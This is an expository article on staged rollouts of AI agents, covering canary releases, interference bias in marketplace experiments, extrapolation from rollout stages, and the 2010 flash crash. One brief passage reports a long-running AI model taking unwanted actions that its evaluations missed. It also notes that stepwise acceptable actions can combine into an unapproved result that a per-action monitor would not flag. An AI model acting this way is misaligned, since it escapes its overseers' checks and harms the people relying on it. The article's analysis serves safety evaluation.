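# Staged rollouts of AI agents and the failures that appear only when many agents interact

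## What a staged rollout is and what it is taken to prove

A staged rollout releases a system to growing shares of its users or traffic, with a check before each increase. Software companies use staged rollouts for websites and apps, and AI developers now use versions of them for language models and agents. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools over several steps. One asked to book a weekend in Lisbon might search for flights, compare hotels, fill in the forms and pay. The exposure share, p, is the fraction of the relevant population that runs the new system at a given stage, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Full deployment means that p has reached its intended final value.

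Developers commonly take a rollout that passes its checks as evidence that full deployment will be safe. This is a good inference for many faults, but it is weaker for those that appear only when many agents run at once, when an agent transacts with a particular kind of partner, or when a shock hits all the agents together. A small first group may not encounter any of these conditions.

### How a canary release works

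The first small group to receive a new version is called the canary, and the technique is called a canary release. The name comes from the caged canaries that coal miners carried underground, because toxic gas would kill the bird before it killed the miners. *Canary Release* (2014), a short guide for software developers, lists several ways to pick the group: a random sample of users, the company's own employees, or people in one region.

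Everyone else stays on the old version and serves as the control group. Both groups are observed over the same period. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's engineering guidance, warns against replacing the old version outright and comparing the days before with the days after, because time is one of the largest sources of change in the measurements. For example, people use a service differently on a Monday than on a Sunday. The engineers choose a few metrics, such as failed requests or response time (Google suggests no more than a dozen), and set limits on how far the canary's results may differ from the control group's. If the results stay within those limits, the engineers widen the release. If not, they pause it and route the canary's users back to the old version.

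A staged rollout might release a new version to 1, 5, 25 and then 100 per cent of users. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes a schedule that starts at 1 per cent or less for a few hours to a day, then moves to 10, 50 and 100 per cent. A first stage, or canary, of 10,000 users is enough to reveal within hours that the new version crashes three times as often as the old one, but far too small to show whether people will be slightly less likely to return next month. Subtler effects like this are measured in the larger stages, and Spotify advises against even looking at such metrics during the canary.

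Google's worked example shows the appeal of the method. Suppose a faulty version fails 20 per cent of the requests it receives. Releasing it to only 5 per cent of traffic reduces the overall failure rate from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, and the engineers learn the same thing about the fault. They have to measure the canary separately, because an overall error rate of 1 per cent might pass for ordinary noise.

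Real traffic also exposes defects that tests miss, because no test environment is identical to the live service and artificial traffic poorly reproduces the variety and history of real use. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate from the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. Waze was assessing its own practice, but preventing that many incidents is a large benefit for a few hours' delay.

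### Staged release of AI models

The best-known early staged release in AI was staged by model size rather than by number of users. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It published the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger models for fake news, impersonation and spam, and wanted time to study each size before releasing the next. OpenAI monitored public forums and found some discussion of misuse but no direct misuse. The paper acknowledges that this finding is limited, because highly skilled groups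 such as state-backed hackers are hard to observe.

OpenAI now calls its general policy iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes AI progress as a continuous series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and concludes that developers make each new system safe by studying the one already in use. Releasing a model lets the developer see how people use and misuse it, and gives society time to adapt before a stronger one arrives. An ordinary canary release has no equivalent of the second benefit, since nobody outside the company needs to notice the release.

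Miles Brundage, a co-author of the GPT-2 report and former head of policy research at OpenAI, helped to shape the policy but has criticised it. He accused the company of rewriting the history of its approach to safety and, according to Fortune (2025), argued that the post subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection about the burden of proof applies to any staged rollout. A developer who sees no harm at one stage can treat that as a reason to proceed or merely as the absence of a reason to stop, and the two call for very different amounts of evidence.

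The best recent support for iterative deployment comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes giving a limited number of its staff a model that could work unaided for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had seen, and then restored limited access. A fixed set of tests would have let those failures through to a wider release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release.

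Limited first releases to outsiders also became prominent in 2026, mostly because of the models' cybersecurity abilities. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that the company did not plan to make the model generally available and would first test new safeguards on a less risky one. By June the company was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the successor current in November, which is available only to vetted organisations. The public can use the same underlying model under the name Fable, with safeguards that limit it in risky areas.

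OpenAI also began with a limited release of GPT-5.6. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), dated 26 June, announced a preview for a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, though OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default. The preview was meant to establish whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had cleared the model for wide release after further testing. Twelve days is short compared with the several weeks, months or sometimes years that *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, gives for substantial research on a model's social effects.

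These releases are cautious, like a canary release, but they lack much of its statistical method. The first users are trusted partners, so they differ from the public in the ways that matter for misuse, and there is usually no control group. Both of OpenAI's stated aims for its preview concern a single user working with a model, not interactions among very many copies of the model.

### The argument from a clean rollout

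The inference from a clean staged rollout to a safe full deployment rests on four premises:

1. Harm at a small exposure share predicts harm at full deployment.
2. The harm appears within the observation window.
3. The metrics capture it.
4. The developer can reverse the rollout in time.

All four are usually plausible for an ordinary software bug. If a page crashes for one user in five, it will do so at any p and within minutes, the crash counter will record it, and the old version will still be available to restore. Performance defects are a familiar exception. Google notes that they typically show only under heavy load, so a small stage with light traffic does not predict the harm they cause.

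Agents make the assumptions behind a staged rollout harder to satisfy, including the assumption that the observation window is long enough. Google advises that a canary should last at least as long as one unit of the work being tested, so a one-day canary is too short for an agent that works on a task for a week. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a mandatory testing period before a developer may use a new model internally, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. It argues in part that swarms of agents, long tasks and memory produce problems that are harder to bring out in short periods.

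Metrics are also a problem. OpenAI found with its long-running model that a series of steps can each look acceptable but together lead to a result nobody would have approved. A monitor that scores each action separately would report no problems in that stage of the rollout.

Of the premises behind a staged rollout, people are most inclined to take for granted that it can be reversed. Sending users back to an old version stops new harm, but it does not undo a payment, an email or a published file. In 2022, Stability AI began releasing its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by offering access to a hosted copy before releasing the weights, the numbers that make up the model. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked 12 days later, and the remaining stages no longer controlled anything.

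### More trials of a rare fault

Scale can make the first premise false in two ways. The simpler is that full deployment means more runs. A fault that strikes one run in a million will probably not appear in a test of 10,000 runs, but it will appear about ten times a day in a service that handles 10 million runs daily.

Statisticians have a standard way to say how much a clean record shows. Let q be the true probability that a run fails. If runs are independent, the chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on q is the value at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

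(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, which concerns small medical trials, gives the exact formula. The approximation 3/n is known as the rule of three. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At 10 million runs a day, the test therefore can't rule out 3,000 failures a day, though the true number may well be zero.

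*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling evidence on the harms of treatments, warns that "zero events detected" does not show a treatment to be harmless. It recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. These questions correspond to the premises about metrics and the observation window in a staged rollout.

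A staged rollout handles rare faults fairly well because each stage supplies more trials than the one before. In the service with 10 million runs a day, a 1 per cent stage produces 10,000 runs in under two and a half hours. One clean day at each of 1, 5 and 25 per cent adds up to 3.1 million runs, and the bound falls from 3,000 possible failures a day to about 10. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a formal version of this argument that Bishop and colleagues devised for self-driving vehicles. They tie the stages of deployment to a cautious lower bound on the probability that the vehicles will operate without failure over a set future period. This keeps early risk small, and safe operation gradually raises that lower bound.

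Testers can even estimate the risk of faults that have not yet appeared. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for language models that sometimes give dangerous answers. They measured the probability that each query would produce a bad answer, which can be tiny and still above zero, rather than recording only whether it did. They took the ten riskiest queries in a small test, fitted a line to the way risk rises towards the extreme of the distribution, and extended it to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method is imprecise and sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test, but it is useful when no other estimate is available.

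All of these calculations assume that the risk is present from the start, so more trials reveal more of it. The rule of three treats q as a constant and the runs as independent. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

### A failure rate that depends on the exposure share

Scale also matters when agents interact, because the failure rate then changes as the system spreads. The constant q becomes a function q(p). Clean runs at p = 0.01 put a bound on q(0.01), but no matter how many there are, they put no bound on q(1) unless we know something about how the two rates are related.

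An interaction-driven failure is a harm that arises from how agents affect one another, even if each behaves acceptably when tested alone. For example, a navigation app gives good advice when it sends one driver around a traffic jam through a quiet side street. If it sends every driver there, it moves the jam to the side street, though no single instruction was a mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that minor problems that are tolerable in isolation can compound across many agents, possibly through feedback between them, and that this is not obvious from inspecting a single agent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further, claiming that safety tests of single agents cannot predict such dynamics at all. A staged rollout is a better test because even 1 per cent of a large user base puts many agents into the real world. But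 those agents are thinly spread and mostly encounter the world as it was before the release.

Some interactions need a particular counterparty, the person, firm or agent on the other side, whom the deployer doesn't control. For the agent booking a weekend in Lisbon, the counterparty is the hotel or the software that manages its prices and refunds. An agent may deal sensibly with a human clerk but badly with another company's agent. If hardly any hotels use agents during the rollout, the stage will show no problem even if the agent would have dealt badly with them.

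Interaction also distorts the comparison a canary release depends on, because one participant's treatment can affect another's outcome. This effect is called interference. Suppose a ticket seller gives some customers a faster way to buy. Because the number of seats is fixed, those customers get more of the good ones and the other customers get fewer. The difference between the groups then overstates what the feature would do if everyone had it.

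Engineers know a technical version of this problem, in which the canary affects the control. Google gives the example of a user who sends one request to the canary and the next to the control. The canary's answer can change the second request, and so change how the control behaves. The canary and the control may also share databases and networks, so a bad release can slow both and leave little difference between them. Google therefore recommends checking the service's health against absolute limits as well as comparing the two groups. That helps when the shared damage is large enough to detect, but at 1 per cent exposure it often will not be.

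## Online platform experiments: predicting full deployment from a small share

Online marketplaces and social networks ran staged rollouts on people who affect one another well before AI agents came into use. Statisticians who study these platforms have measured how much results from a small stage can differ from those at full deployment, and have proposed ways to predict the full results from the small stage.

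### How rarely two users of the new version meet

Suppose a platform gives each participant the new version at random with probability p. The chance that all members of a given group of k participants have it is pᵏ. At 1 per cent exposure, all members have the new version in one pair in 10,000 and one trio in a million. At 10 per cent exposure, the figures are one pair in 100 and one trio in 1,000.

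Even a small stage on a large platform will include some pairs in which both users have the new version. A hypothetical platform with a million users, each regularly dealing with 20 others, has 10 million pairs. A 1 per cent stage gives the new version to 10,000 users and to both members of about 1,000 pairs. By the rule of three, if none of the 10,000 users has a problem, up to 300 users could still have one at full deployment. If none of the 1,000 pairs has a problem, up to 30,000 pairs still could. (This treats the pairs as independent, although some share a member.) Going from 1 to 100 per cent multiplies the number of users with the new version by 100, the number of pairs in which both have it by 10,000, and the number of groups of three in which all have it by a million.

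The arithmetic assumes random assignment. If a platform instead released the new version to a whole cluster of people who mostly deal with one another, it would produce many more of these pairs at the same p.

### Evidence from eBay and Airbnb

In a small rollout stage, pairs in which only one side has the new version far outnumber pairs in which both do. At 1 per cent exposure, the ratio is 198 to 1. These mixed pairs cause interference between the group with the new version and the group without it.

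Platforms usually want to know the total treatment effect, which is the average outcome if everyone has a feature minus the average outcome if nobody does. They usually estimate it by subtracting the control group's average from the treated group's. Blake and Coey (2014), in *Why marketplace experimentation is harder than it seems*, used an eBay test of marketing emails to show that this estimate exaggerated the emails' effectiveness by about a factor of two, as Holtz and Aral (2020) recount in *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments*.

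Like the ticket seller's customers, eBay's buyers compete for a limited supply. If someone who got an email outbids someone who did not, the difference between the groups grows by two purchases, although eBay has sold one item either way. Blake and Coey reduced this problem by comparing auctions in which most bidders were in the treated group with auctions in which most were in the control group, instead of comparing individual people. This removes competition between the groups within an auction. Holtz and Aral note that some bias can remain because auctions also affect one another.

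Advertising exchanges have a similar problem. *Randomization and The Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on Auction Experiments* (2016) contrasts experiments that assign all bidders in an auction to the same group with experiments that let treated and control bidders meet. The first design is cleaner, but the two groups can still affect each other if an advertiser pays for all its auctions from one budget, because money spent in treated auctions is unavailable in control auctions.

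Interference can bias an estimate in either direction. Wang's *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace* gives two examples from eBay. In the first, eBay advises some sellers to lower their prices. Buyers may move to them from other sellers, and the experiment will show a gain although total sales have not changed. In the second, eBay improves the ranking of auction items for the test group, who then engage more with auctions. The control group's ranking favours auctions that are about to end, when a sale is easiest to win, so the control group is credited with much of the benefit and the experiment estimates it poorly. *Interference Produces False-Positive Pricing Experiments* (Roemheld and Rao, 2024) describes the pricing problem in ordinary online shops, where recommendations make it easier to switch by showing customers the prices of similar products.

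The most direct measurement comes from Airbnb. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run side by side on 2.6 million listings for six days in March 2019. In both, guests paid higher platform fees for treated listings than for control listings. The researchers grouped the listings into clusters of up to about 1,000 that guests tended to view in the same search session. In a quarter of the clusters, they assigned the fee to each listing separately. In the rest, they assigned one fee to the whole cluster, so that a guest comparing similar listings would mostly see the same fee.

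Assigning fees listing by listing gave an estimated loss of 0.345 bookings per listing, while assigning them by cluster gave an estimate of 0.277. At least a fifth of the first estimate was therefore due to interference, and the true share is probably higher because guests also compare listings from different clusters. The interference likely arose because guests who saw both fees side by side chose the cheaper listing. Hosts copying one another is a less likely explanation, because only about 21 per cent of them had looked at even one competing listing in their area in the month before the experiment.

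### Why a larger stage does not remove the bias

Holtz and colleagues use a simple model that shows where the error comes from. In slightly altered notation, a seller's outcome is

Y = a + bz + gρ + noise,

where z is 1 if the seller has the treatment and 0 if not, and ρ is the share of the seller's competitors who have it. The direct effect is b and the spillover from competitors is g. Under random assignment, both groups have about the same share of treated competitors, namely p. The treated group averages a + b + gp, the control group averages a + gp, and the difference is b. Full deployment would change the average by b + g. The experiment misses the whole of g, and p has dropped out of the error, so a stage at 50 per cent is as biased as one at 1 per cent. Chen and Li (2024), in *Just Ramp-Up*, prove this for a more general model in which spillovers can travel through several links of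 a network.

The signs of b and g determine whether this matters for safety. On Airbnb they were opposite, because a higher fee reduced a listing's bookings and a competitor's higher fee restored some of them. The experiment therefore overstated the harm, which errs on the side of caution. If an agent's errors also cause errors in the agents it deals with, b and g have the same sign and the experiment understates the harm. The worst case for a staged rollout is an agent that does its own tasks better while making everyone else's harder. The comparison then shows an improvement at every stage, even if full deployment does net harm.

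But the developer can still find g in the same data by averaging over the whole population instead of comparing the two groups. In this model, the population average is a + (b + g)p, which changes by b + g as p goes from 0 to 1. Measuring that average at two different exposure shares is therefore enough to estimate the effect of full deployment.

### Extrapolating from the stages

*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) extends this idea to effects that need several participants at once. It is the best defence of staged rollouts against the objection that they miss interactions, because it uses the successive stages to learn about full deployment. One example in the paper is LinkedIn, which may release a feature to 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of users over five days and take measurements throughout.

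Let F(p) be the average outcome over the whole population at exposure share p. The total treatment effect is F(1) − F(0). The method makes the following assumptions:

- Each participant's outcome depends only on their own version and on the versions of a fixed set of neighbours. The experimenter doesn't need to know who the neighbours are.
- The outcome is a sum of effects, each of which appears when everyone in some particular group has the new version. No such group has more than β members, and the experimenter knows β.
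- The network and the effects stay the same over the course of the rollout, and measurement errors are independent.

Under random assignment, everyone in a group of k has the new version with probability pᵏ, so an effect that needs that group contributes its size times pᵏ to the average. Adding up all the effects gives

F(p) = c₀ + c₁p + c₂p² + … + c_β p^β,

where each coefficient adds up the effects of groups of one size and divides by the population. The arithmetic that makes interactions rare in a small stage also fixes the shape of the curve. A polynomial of degree β has β + 1 coefficients, so a baseline measurement and β stages determine it completely. The experimenter can then calculate its value at p = 1 without ever going there.

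A social platform that adds a "hangout room" for up to five people might reasonably set β = 5, since any effect of the feature occurs within one such group. β can be much smaller than a person's number of neighbours. For example, colleagues, relatives and old school friends may each affect a person as a group, without any interaction between the groups.

Cortez and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased. It was also unbiased in their simulations on random networks, while the usual comparison of two groups was biased however many people took part. The simulated outcomes satisfied the low-degree assumption, so the simulations test the method but not whether real platforms meet that assumption.

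The drawback is that the variance of the estimate grows as (β/p)^(2β) for evenly spaced stages ending at p. If the last stage is at 20 per cent, this factor is 25 for β = 1, 10,000 for β = 2 and about 95 trillion for β = 5. A larger population reduces the variance, but only in proportion to its size.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a new agent makes fewer mistakes than the old one when it works alone, but pairs of new agents sometimes get in each other's way. Over the whole population, the number of failures per 10,000 tasks is

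F(p) = 10 − 4p + 30p².

| Exposure share | Failures per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 5% | 9.875 |
| 10% | 9.9 |
| 25% | 10.875 |
| 50% | 15.5 |
| 100% | 36 |

The failure rate looks slightly lower than the baseline at both the 5 and 10 per cent stages. A developer who checks only for harm will proceed, although full deployment will more than triple the failure rate. The rate is lowest at an exposure share of about 7 per cent and returns to the baseline at about 13 per cent.

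The method of Cortez and colleagues recovers the right answer from the first three rows. For β = 2 and measurements at 0, 0.05 and 0.10, a standard formula for fitting a polynomial through given points (Lagrange interpolation) gives the value at p = 1 as a weighted sum:

F(1) = 171 × 10 − 360 × 9.875 + 190 × 9.9 = 36.

The weights are large because the measurements lie close together and the target is far away. If the three measurements have independent errors of equal size, the forecast's error is √(171² + 360² + 190²), or about 440, times the error in a single measurement. Suppose the developer observes 10 million tasks at each stage, the daily traffic of the service in the earlier example. At about 10 failures per 10,000 tasks, chance variation gives each measurement a standard error of about 0.1. The forecast then has a standard error of about 44, which is larger than the forecast. Reducing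 it to 1 would take almost 20 billion tasks per stage.

Larger stages improve the prediction far more than longer ones. With measurements at 0, 25 and 50 per cent, the weights are 3, −8 and 6, and the multiplier falls from 440 to about 10. One day of traffic per stage would then predict full deployment to within about 1 failure per 10,000 tasks. By 25 per cent, the developer hardly needs the polynomial, because the increase from 10 to 10.875 is already clear in the data. However, half the population has used the agent by the end of the second stage, which is a lot of exposure for a test meant to limit it.

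Choosing the wrong degree distorts the forecast even more than noise does. If the developer assumes that participants do not interact in groups and sets β = 1, a straight line through the measurements at 0 and 10 per cent predicts 9 failures at full deployment. Suppose that β = 2 but the agents also interfere in groups of three, which adds 100p³ to the failure rate. This term adds only 0.1 at the 10 per cent stage, but at full deployment the quadratic forecast is 50.5 and the true value is 136.

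Cortez and colleagues discuss this choice and recommend erring towards a low β, because a high-degree polynomial swings widely outside the range of the measurements. This is sensible advice for estimating how a feature will affect website use, but it is risky for a safety check, because choosing a low β means assuming that no harms require larger groups. A developer could instead calculate forecasts for several values of β and treat wide differences between them as a sign that the stages are too small to support any forecast.

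F(0.05) and F(0.10) also come from different days, so changes over time can distort the forecast. If the failure rate drifts by 1 per cent between the two, or 0.1 failures per 10,000 tasks, a weight of 190 shifts the forecast by 19 failures per 10,000 tasks. Cortez and colleagues suggest correcting for such changes with participants who remain at their baseline outcomes throughout. This works only if enough people are unaffected by the new version, and they are hard to identify when the network is unknown. The developer therefore has to weigh the bias from interference when comparing groups on the same day against the bias from other changes when comparing populations on different days.

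### Thresholds and saturation

Cortez and colleagues say that their low-degree assumption generally excludes threshold models, in which an effect appears only once enough neighbours have the new version. It also generally excludes saturation models, in which further neighbours eventually stop adding anything. The reason is algebraic. Suppose an agent fails whenever at least three of its five partners run the new version. It might seem that β = 3 is enough, with one effect for each group of three. But four such partners form four groups of three, and five partners form ten, while the agent still fails only once. The formula has to correct for the surplus:

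failure = (groups of three) − 3 × (groups of four) + 6 × (groups of five).

With four partners this gives 4 − 3 = 1, and with five it gives 10 − 15 + 6 = 1. The correction needs a term for the whole set of partners, so the degree is five. Saturation needs the same kind of correction. If one partner with the new version has the full effect and a second adds nothing, the formula must subtract a term for the pair, and larger sets need further corrections, up to the full set of partners.

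The method might in principle still be manageable with five partners, but with 20 it would need 20 stages after the baseline, and its estimates would be too noisy to use. Such an effect would also be almost undetectable in small stages. In another invented example, an agent fails once at least half of its 20 partners run the new version. About 7 agents in a million would fail at 10 per cent exposure, compared with 1.4 per cent of agents at 25 per cent exposure and 59 per cent at 50 per cent exposure. Epidemics also have a threshold, since an infection spreads widely only if each case causes more than one new case on average.

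Cortez and colleagues have a reasonable reply. F(p) is an average over a whole population, so it may change smoothly and simply with p even if individuals behave in complicated ways. The example with 20 partners partly supports this, because the average has no sudden jump, although each agent does. But a smooth curve can be almost flat over all the stages the developer has tried, and then no method can predict its later rise from the data.

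The method works best on sparse networks. As the population grows, its error is guaranteed to approach zero only if the number of neighbours per participant grows very slowly. If everyone trades at one market price or waits in one queue, every participant is a neighbour of every other, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Getting more from the same stages

The same research group later acknowledged that the variance is "prohibitively high" when the degree is above 1 and the exposure share is small. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2025) therefore proposes choosing part of the population first and running the whole staged rollout inside it. A developer willing to expose 10 per cent of users could pick a fifth of the population and raise the exposure share there to 50 per cent, so that the forecast extrapolates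 to full exposure from 50 per cent instead of 10.

This reduces the variance but introduces a bias, because the design misses interactions between people inside and outside the chosen part. In the example above, their formulas show that if the developer picks the fifth at random, measurement error is multiplied by about 51 instead of 440, but the expected forecast falls from 36 failures to 12. A random fifth contains only a small share of each member's partners, so the estimate leaves out most of the pair effect. The bias shrinks if the developer picks clusters whose members deal mainly with each other. However, clusters also tend to differ from one another, and Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues find that this raises the variance again.

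Chen and Li instead pool the data from all stages in a single regression. They consider a typical schedule in which 2, 5, 10, 25 and then 50 per cent of people get the new version. Within one stage, people with and without the new version have about the same share of neighbours who have it, so comparing the two groups misses the spillover. In the pooled data, people with the new version come mostly from the later stages, when more of their neighbours have it too. The regression can therefore pick up part of the spillover, even without information about the network. Running the same stage again adds data but does not help the regression pick up the spillover.

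How much this helps again depends on the largest stage. With a baseline and one stage at share c, the simple regression removes a fraction c/(2 − c) of the bias, which is a third at 50 per cent exposure and only about 5 per cent at 10 per cent exposure. In simulations, Chen and Li got much better results from graph neural networks, machine-learning models that take the map of connections as an input. Chen and Li's mathematical results assume that spillovers simply add up and that nothing carries over from one stage to the next. The first assumption makes F(p) a straight line, so their analysis does not cover pairs of agents that cause harm only in combination.

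### When interference changes the launch decision

A biased estimate does not always lead to a bad decision. *When Does Interference Matter?* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2025) models a platform with a limited number of listings, such as a lodging website. The platform gives a new feature to a random share of arriving customers, compares their bookings with those of the rest, and launches the feature if a standard statistical test finds a significant improvement.

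This simple procedure works well for many features. Johari and colleagues call a feature sign-consistent if it moves the chance of a booking in the same direction whether many listings are available or only a few. A clearer checkout page is a plausible example. If such a feature has no overall effect, it has no effect at any level of availability, so the experiment compares two identical versions and the test gives false alarms no more often than it should. The test also detects real effects better than one based on an unbiased estimate, because interference inflates the measured difference and removing the bias adds a lot of noise. For a yes-or-no decision about this kind of feature, a platform may be better off not correcting the bias.

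The result fails for features that help under some conditions and hurt under others. Johari and colleagues give the example of a ride-sharing company that lowers prices when many drivers are free and raises them when few are. For such features, the simple test can perform arbitrarily worse than one that corrects for interference, both at avoiding false alarms and at detecting real effects. They also cite other research on pricing experiments in which the estimated effect on revenue or profit can have the wrong sign.

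The agent in the worked example behaves much like a feature of this second kind, since it reduces failures when few others run it and increases them when many do. Launching such an agent also changes the conditions it works in. An agent that books more quickly when rooms are plentiful will make rooms scarce more often at full deployment, and a small stage includes few hours when rooms are scarce. A developer deciding whether to launch must also weigh the harm against the benefits, which requires knowing how large the harm will be. Johari and colleagues consider correcting for interference essential when the size of the effect matters.

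## The flash crash of 6 May 2010: trading programs that had worked before

Interaction between participants can do much more damage, and do it faster, in a financial market than in a marketplace experiment. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell 5 to 6 per cent in under five minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour, with no news that explained either move. The trading programs behind this "flash crash" followed fixed rules and were far simpler than AI agents. But they affected one another through a shared price, and some had behaved much the same way on the preceding days without doing harm.

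The standard account comes from the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who released joint findings on 30 September 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* contains those findings and a preliminary version from May.

### How the crash unfolded

The steepest selling began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or protect themselves against a fall. Each contract was worth a little over $50,000. Prices had been falling for much of the day after bad economic and political news from Europe, and buyers had become scarce.

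At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge the shares it owned. The joint report doesn't name the company, but CNNMoney (2010) noted that it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how soon it would finish.

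High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These firms use fast programs to buy and sell many times a minute while holding few contracts at any moment. Long-term investors also bought, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs passed the selling pressure on to the stock market by buying E-minis while selling shares or units of a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

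Between 2:41 and 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the E-mini fell by about 3 per cent. They then traded largely with one another, which the joint report likens to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell another 1.7 per cent. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. The sell program had sold about 35,000 contracts and had 40,000 left to sell.

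At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of pending orders would move the price by more than 6 index points, a little over half a per cent. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The price steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the fall.

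Many individual shares traded at their most extreme prices after the E-mini had begun to recover. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). Apple's shares briefly traded at almost $100,000. These prices came from stub quotes, placeholder orders that dealers left far from the real price because they were required to quote at all times. Once the real buyers had withdrawn, automatic orders to sell at any price could be filled only at the placeholder prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

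### Selling a fixed share of a growing volume

Limiting sales to 9 per cent of volume is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A busy market can usually absorb more selling than a quiet one, but volume counts trades, and the same contract can change hands many times before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. According to the blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the initial selling raised volume, which made the program sell faster.

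A simple model shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose other traders would exchange V contracts a minute anyway, and each contract the program sells changes hands h times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells s contracts in one minute, its sales in the next are

s′ = 0.09 × (V + hs).

If V is 10,000 and each contract changes hands twice (h = 2), sales settle at about 1,100 a minute. If each changes hands eight times (h = 8), they settle at about 3,200. Above roughly 11 times (1 ÷ 0.09), sales never settle, and each minute's sales exceed the last. Even below that threshold, the program sells almost three times as fast at h = 8 as at h = 2, with no change to its instructions. The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that the real market passed the threshold.

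On an ordinary day h is low, because a high-frequency trader who buys a contract soon finds someone who will buy it and hold it. So the program's speed depended on what other firms' programs did with the contracts it had sold them.

### High-frequency traders on the day

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined whether those other programs had changed their behaviour. They had records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on each side, more than 15,000 in all. They used trading on the first three days to identify intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold all day but kept their holdings small. They called the 16 most active "High Frequency Traders" and the others, about 190 on a typical day, "Market Makers". They classed the remaining accounts by how much they traded and whether they ended the day with a large net purchase or sale.

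Both groups of intermediaries had limited room to take on more contracts. Over the four days, the High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. The sell program was more than ten times as large as these two maximums combined.

Kirilenko and colleagues then measured how each group's holdings changed from second to second in relation to the current price change and those of the previous 20 seconds. The High Frequency Traders' pattern was almost the same while prices collapsed as on the three days before, with only one price coefficient differing significantly. The Market Makers' pattern changed.

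The High Frequency Traders also kept trading just ahead of price moves. On the three earlier days, they accounted for 34 per cent of sales to buyers waiting at the best price, but 55 per cent of the last 100 contracts sold this way before the price dropped. The figures for 6 May were similar. This practice costs slower traders a fraction of a price step in a well-supplied market, but could help to remove the last buyers when hardly any are left.

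Finding no significant change does not prove that nothing changed. The data also cover only completed trades, so they can't show when a firm cancelled unfilled orders. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone monitoring a rollout, because comparing these 16 accounts with their own past trading would have given little reason to raise an alarm during the fall.

### The earlier order and a trial on a calm day

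The joint report found only two other single-day sell programs of this size or larger in the E-mini during the previous twelve months, one of them run by the same company. For that earlier sale, the company combined manual trading with several algorithms that took price, time and volume into account. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

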